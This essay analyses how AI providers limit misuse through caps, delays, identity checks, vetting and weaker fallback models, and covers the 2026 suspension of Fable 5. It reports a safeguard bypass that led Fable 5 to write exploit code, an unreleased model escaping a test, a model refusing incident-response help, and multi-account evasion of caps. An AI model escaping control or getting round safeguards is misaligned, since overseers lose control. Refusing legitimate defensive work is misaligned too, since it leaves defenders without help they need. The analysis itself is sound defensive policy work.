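Besides slowing access, providers can limit a user's total output, charge more, ask for identification, or have a weaker model answer. The argument that slow answers still help malicious users holds only if they need limited output, the output keeps its value, waiting barely lengthens their projects, and they are willing to wait. A control reduces that help if it makes one of these conditions false or withholds the answer altogether.

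| Control | How it reduces uplift | Whom it hinders most | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per minute | Restricts output, but only at very high volumes | Spammers, people who copy models | Almost none |
| Low daily cap | Lengthens the project | People with deadlines, long automated attacks | High for programmers and other heavy users |
| Total cap on a sensitive subject | Leaves the user short of output for good | Patient people who need many answers | High for specialists in the subject |
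| Delay on flagged requests | Lets the output lose value or the user lose interest | Live fraudsters, intruders, impulsive people | A long wait after every false alarm |
| Higher price | Makes large volumes unprofitable | Mass fraudsters | Everyone pays more |
| Identity check | Ties a cap to a person and makes misuse traceable | People with many accounts or a fear of arrest | Less privacy |
| Vetted access | Keeps the answer from everyone else | Outsiders | Delays and paperwork for professionals |
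| Weaker model for sensitive requests | Lowers the quality of the answer | People whose task is too hard for the weaker model | Worse answers after a false alarm |

Raising the price works much like capping volume. The bulk fraudster in the earlier example made $80,000 a month more by having a model tailor a million messages. At 300 tokens each, those messages would cost him $12,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens. Anthropic would have to charge about $267 per million, nearly seven times as much, to cancel that gain. At that higher price, someone who wanted 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay only $160, which is unlikely to stop anyone planning a serious attack.

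### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use now

All three companies set rate and spending limits, but these are too loose to slow down someone with a few hundred questions. For sensitive subjects, Anthropic and OpenAI rely more on blocking requests and vetting customers.

Anthropic used both a fallback model and vetted access when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older, weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. A small group of vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic has since moved vetted access for security work into its Cyber Verification Program.

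OpenAI began a similar programme in February, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles in security work, while a limited number of organisations could use more permissive models. In April OpenAI added more tiers, and the top one offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work. A successor followed in May as a limited preview, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

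Ansari lists the controls described in Google's documentation as of May 2026. Business customers have quotas on requests and tokens, which they can ask Google to raise. They can also adjust how strictly Google filters four kinds of content, including dangerous content. They must accept extra safety terms before using certain advanced models through Google's cloud, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

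None of the three companies seems to publish a lifetime cap on answers about a sensitive subject or a policy of delaying answers to suspicious requests.

### Why a total cap can stop a patient attacker

Suppose someone needs 300 answers about a dangerous area of biology. With a cap of ten answers a day, he has them all after 30 days, and with a cap of two a day, he has them after 150. If the provider instead limits each customer to 100 answers on the subject in total, he will be 200 short however long he waits.

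The worked example for the uplift model can show how much this matters. There, an attacker wants 20 queries a day, and AI raises his average chance of success from 1% to 10%. A total cap of *C* queries gives him *C*/20 days of work with AI. If he then carries on at the slower pace of someone without it, his average chance of success, in percent, is

10 − 9 × exp(−*C*/1,080).

A total cap of 100 queries leaves him a 1.8% chance, which removes about nine tenths of the uplift. This holds however easy he finds it to wait, because waiting brings him no more answers. A cap of four queries a day leaves him a 7.4% chance if a day of waiting takes a tenth of the effort of a day's work.

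The formula probably overstates how well the cap works. It assumes that the AI helps an attacker only while he is using it, but a sensible attacker would use his 100 queries on the hardest parts of the project and keep the answers. The cap also does nothing against someone who needs only four answers. And it can never reset, because a cap of 100 a year would let the man who needs 300 answers finish in two years.

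A provider also has to recognise which questions to count. If its classifier detects only half of them, a cap of 100 lets 200 through. A provider would cap these questions instead of refusing them all because students, doctors and attackers ask many of the same ones, and most are harmless one at a time. A total cap makes sense when a dangerous project needs many more answers than an ordinary user does.

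A cap on questions works badly when honest specialists need to ask more than an attacker does. A microbiologist might ask 1,000 questions a year about a subject where an attacker needs 300, so any cap low enough to stop the attacker would stop her within months. The provider would have to exempt her, and to do that safely it would have to know who she is.

### When one person has several accounts

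Providers apply limits per account or per organisation, so someone with *n* accounts gets *n* times the limit. With 20 accounts, a cap of ten queries a day becomes 200. A total cap multiplies in the same way. The table gives the attacker's average chance of success in the uplift example.

| Total cap per account | With one account | With 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| 300 queries | 3.2% | 10% |
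| 1,000 queries | 6.4% | 10% |

With 20 accounts, even the strictest of these caps leaves him most of the uplift. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards which consider a user's requests together need something more, such as a reliable way to link identities or a cost for each new one. The problem already exists on a large scale. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 relay servers that share pooled AI accounts among customers whose identities the provider can't see.

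A cap therefore depends on an identity check. If a provider allowed only one account per verified person, the attacker who needs 300 answers under a cap of 100 would need three identities. He could get them, but each one would take effort and add to the risk that somebody reports him. If new accounts are free, he can open all three himself with almost no risk.

An identity check can also help without a cap, by discouraging people who fear arrest. In the uplift example, the AI adds $90 million to the expected damage from ten attempts a year. If the identity check deterred half the attackers from using the AI, that added damage would fall to $45 million, even if every answer still came instantly.

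### How the controls hold up against stronger adversaries

Ansari rated each of 20 controls against users with different levels of resources. The highest level includes intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks. In the table, "access control" means serving only identified customers whom the provider has authorised.

| Control | Low-capability user | Medium-capability user | High-capability user |
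|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Identity checks | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Access control | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Filtering of outputs | Adequate | Partial | Partial |

Rate limits get the same three ratings against deployers, meaning companies that build a model into a service for others. A deployer with the resources of a state is the hardest adversary in the survey. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 controls inadequate against it and the other three, including rate limits, partial. He gives rate limits a partial rating because he thinks even a state that runs its own computers would have to go through a provider's platform to reach commercial scale. Rate limits do not apply to someone who retrains a model, because that person is changing the model rather than querying it.

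These ratings are Ansari's judgements, not measurements, and he chose the more pessimistic rating when he was unsure. But he rated output filtering as if every provider used the most protective version on the market, so an attacker who can choose a provider with weaker filters may do better than the table suggests.

Ansari also rated each control separately, although a cap and an identity check depend on each other. Each is only partial alone, but together they could well be adequate against a user of medium capability. But a state can get many real or invented identities, so a cap that relies on identity checks will probably fail against one too.

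Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. To enforce a cap on a subject, a provider has to keep a record of what each named person asks about it. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws, including the European Union's, allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would require. Having to show a passport may also deter people from asking about an embarrassing illness.

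### How many people to vet

Vetting keeps outsiders from getting the answer no matter how long they wait, and it lets approved professionals work at full speed. Its weakness is that approved people may misuse their access or let someone else use it. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so per year, then with 1,000 approved people, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 10%. With 100,000, the provider should expect ten cases a year.

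In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. OpenAI tried to reach many more defenders and relied on verification to keep out attackers (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). A larger programme helps more defenders, including small teams that no AI company would think to invite, but it is harder to guard. Even with Anthropic's small programme, people outside it gained access on the first day.

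The two approaches are more alike now that Anthropic has opened its programme to individual applicants and OpenAI has reserved some of its models' strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Both companies also offer several levels of access, so a leak at the lowest level exposes less.

### Sending sensitive requests to a weaker model

If Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 responds instead, the user waits no longer than usual but gets at most the help that Opus 4.8, a less capable model, can provide. Waiting longer doesn't get them more help. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so it may refuse the request.

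Anthropic chose to have its classifiers block more harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

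Consider a hypothetical service that gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. With a narrow margin, it flags 90 of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones, or about 10,000. With a wide margin, it flags 98 of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones, or about 50,000. The wide margin catches eight more malicious requests a day but also flags about 40,000 more honest ones.

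The effect on those 40,000 users depends on how the provider handles flagged requests. If it delays each answer by a day, it adds 40,000 days of waiting every day. If a weaker model answers immediately, many users will hardly notice. A wide margin is therefore much easier to justify when the provider sends flagged requests to a weaker model than when it delays them.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic expected the switch to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. But those sessions are not spread evenly across users, and a security engineer may see the switch all day. Joseph Perla, whose company directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic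 changed its safeguards in September to intervene on 85% fewer medical or biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity.

Users also object to hidden restrictions. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its responses to people suspected of trying to copy the technology. A provider that secretly slowed suspicious users could expect similar complaints.

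### What a control can remove when other models are available

A control on one provider's model cannot reduce an attacker's chance of success below what he would have with the best model the control doesn't cover. In the earlier example, the user could switch to a model at home, which limited his loss to seven percentage points. That limit would be the same whether the provider delayed his answers, capped them or banned him.

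The UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, restricting a given model stops having an effect within about half a year. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month, and the provider's model initially gives them a success rate seven percentage points higher than open models do. If that advantage shrinks steadily to zero over six months, it averages 3.5 points, so even a perfect control would prevent only about 21 successful attacks. After that, the provider would have to restrict a newer model to have any effect.

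Some tasks differ greatly from the average. In the institute's tests of long attacks, open-weight models stalled well before the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model probably matters more for long attacks than for short tasks. The gap of four to seven months applies only to hacking.

Attackers who lose access to one AI model do switch to others. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that after AI companies banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved to models on their own machines. But hackers who switch need hardware and the skill to run a model themselves, and they get weaker help for as long as such models lag behind the companies' models.

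Because attackers can switch models, a fallback about as capable as the best open-weight model gives the provider most of the available protection. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback with something much weaker than that, determined attackers would switch to the open-weight model and lose nothing more, while honest users who stayed would get worse answers. Opus 4.8 was probably not far from the right level, since open-weight models had matched Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on short hacking tasks in the institute's tests.

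### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government imposed a much blunter control. On the evening of 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for all customers. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreign nationals.

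*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, says the directive cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Homeland Security News Wire says the government reportedly changed course because unauthorised people had used restricted models and because people could, in some cases, get around the safeguards on public ones.

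Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did not reduce the help people could get from this particular finding, because the same help was available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government may also have worried more about what else the bypass might unlock than about these flaws, and it could not have found that out in an afternoon. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical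 facts.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. The episode also affected OpenAI. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved.

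The suspension delayed everyone by almost three weeks. An attacker with a year-long project could do other work in the meantime and might have finished on the same day anyway. The defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost at least two weeks. OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 had a similar lead, the suspension used up nearly all the time in which defenders would have had the better tool.

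With a reliable identity check, Anthropic could have kept serving American customers, although foreign defenders would still have lost access.

### The case against restrictions

Defenders usually can't choose when they need help. A company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night needs answers that night. If it has to ask 20 questions in sequence and slower access adds ten minutes to each answer, it loses three hours and 20 minutes. The same delay would probably matter less to the intruder, who may have spent weeks preparing and could have asked his questions then.

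Bianco calls the time that defenders lose to safeguards a "safety penalty". He works for Talos, the security research group at Cisco, which sells security products. His main example is the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test. By his account, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco notes that running such models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

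He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse, and keep a fallback ready. Refusals disrupt a team that follows this advice much less, because it can use the same open-weight models as the attackers. His example also concerns a refusal, not a slow answer. A delay of a few seconds would have disrupted Hugging Face's work less than switching models did, but a day's delay would probably have made it switch anyway.

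Drawing on a long career in security, Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to, so finding more flaws helps them little. He adds that defenders have far more work than people to do it, and that AI could do much of that work. Turning models into reliable defensive tools requires many different people to experiment with them, including students, hobbyists and engineers at small companies, and a closed programme leaves most of these people out.

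Saxe also argues that defenders benefited more than attackers from each of the earlier security tools that people feared because both sides could use them, such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. If AI had given attackers a decisive new advantage, he would have expected a visible surge in break-ins by the time he wrote, and he saw none. Homeland Security News Wire similarly argues that AI tools should reach as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too.

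### The case for restrictions

Criminals did not have unrestricted use of the strongest models, so the lack of a surge that Saxe observed is weaker evidence than it would be if those models had been available to everyone without safeguards.

Metasploit is also an imperfect comparison because it provides exploits that have already been written, whereas the newest models can find new flaws and carry out a long attack with little human help. Wider access would help defenders find flaws faster too, but many of them can't fix the flaws they already know about, as the open-source maintainers' backlog showed. As long as fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, wider access could help attackers sooner than defenders.

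Restricting some uses of a model can also let a provider release the rest of it sooner. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a very broad filter for biology and narrowed it over the following weeks. Without that filter, the company says, it would have held back the whole model for weeks or months. Programmers, translators and students got a better model earlier, while biologists got worse answers for a time. A provider can loosen strict rules later, as Anthropic did in September, but it can't take back answers it has already given.

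A software maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people from a pathogen. Open access to dangerous biological instructions would also help few defenders, because most work on vaccines and treatments does not require them. Saxe's argument is about cybersecurity, and he accepts that the evidence might one day favour locking down a model.

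How much inconvenience a restriction can justify depends heavily on how severe the harm is. In the uplift example, the AI adds $90 million of expected damage a year. A control that removed all of it and affected ten million honest users would be worthwhile if it cost each of them less than $9 a year. If each successful attack did $10 billion of damage instead of $100 million, the limit would be $900. A successful ordinary fraud costs the victim thousands of dollars, so a provider would have to prevent a great many of them to justify even a small nuisance to every user.

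Vetting can reduce the conflict between limiting misuse and helping defenders, because it gives approved security teams fast, capable help without giving it to outsiders. But approval takes days or weeks, so a team that applies during a break-in may not get access until the intruder has gone.
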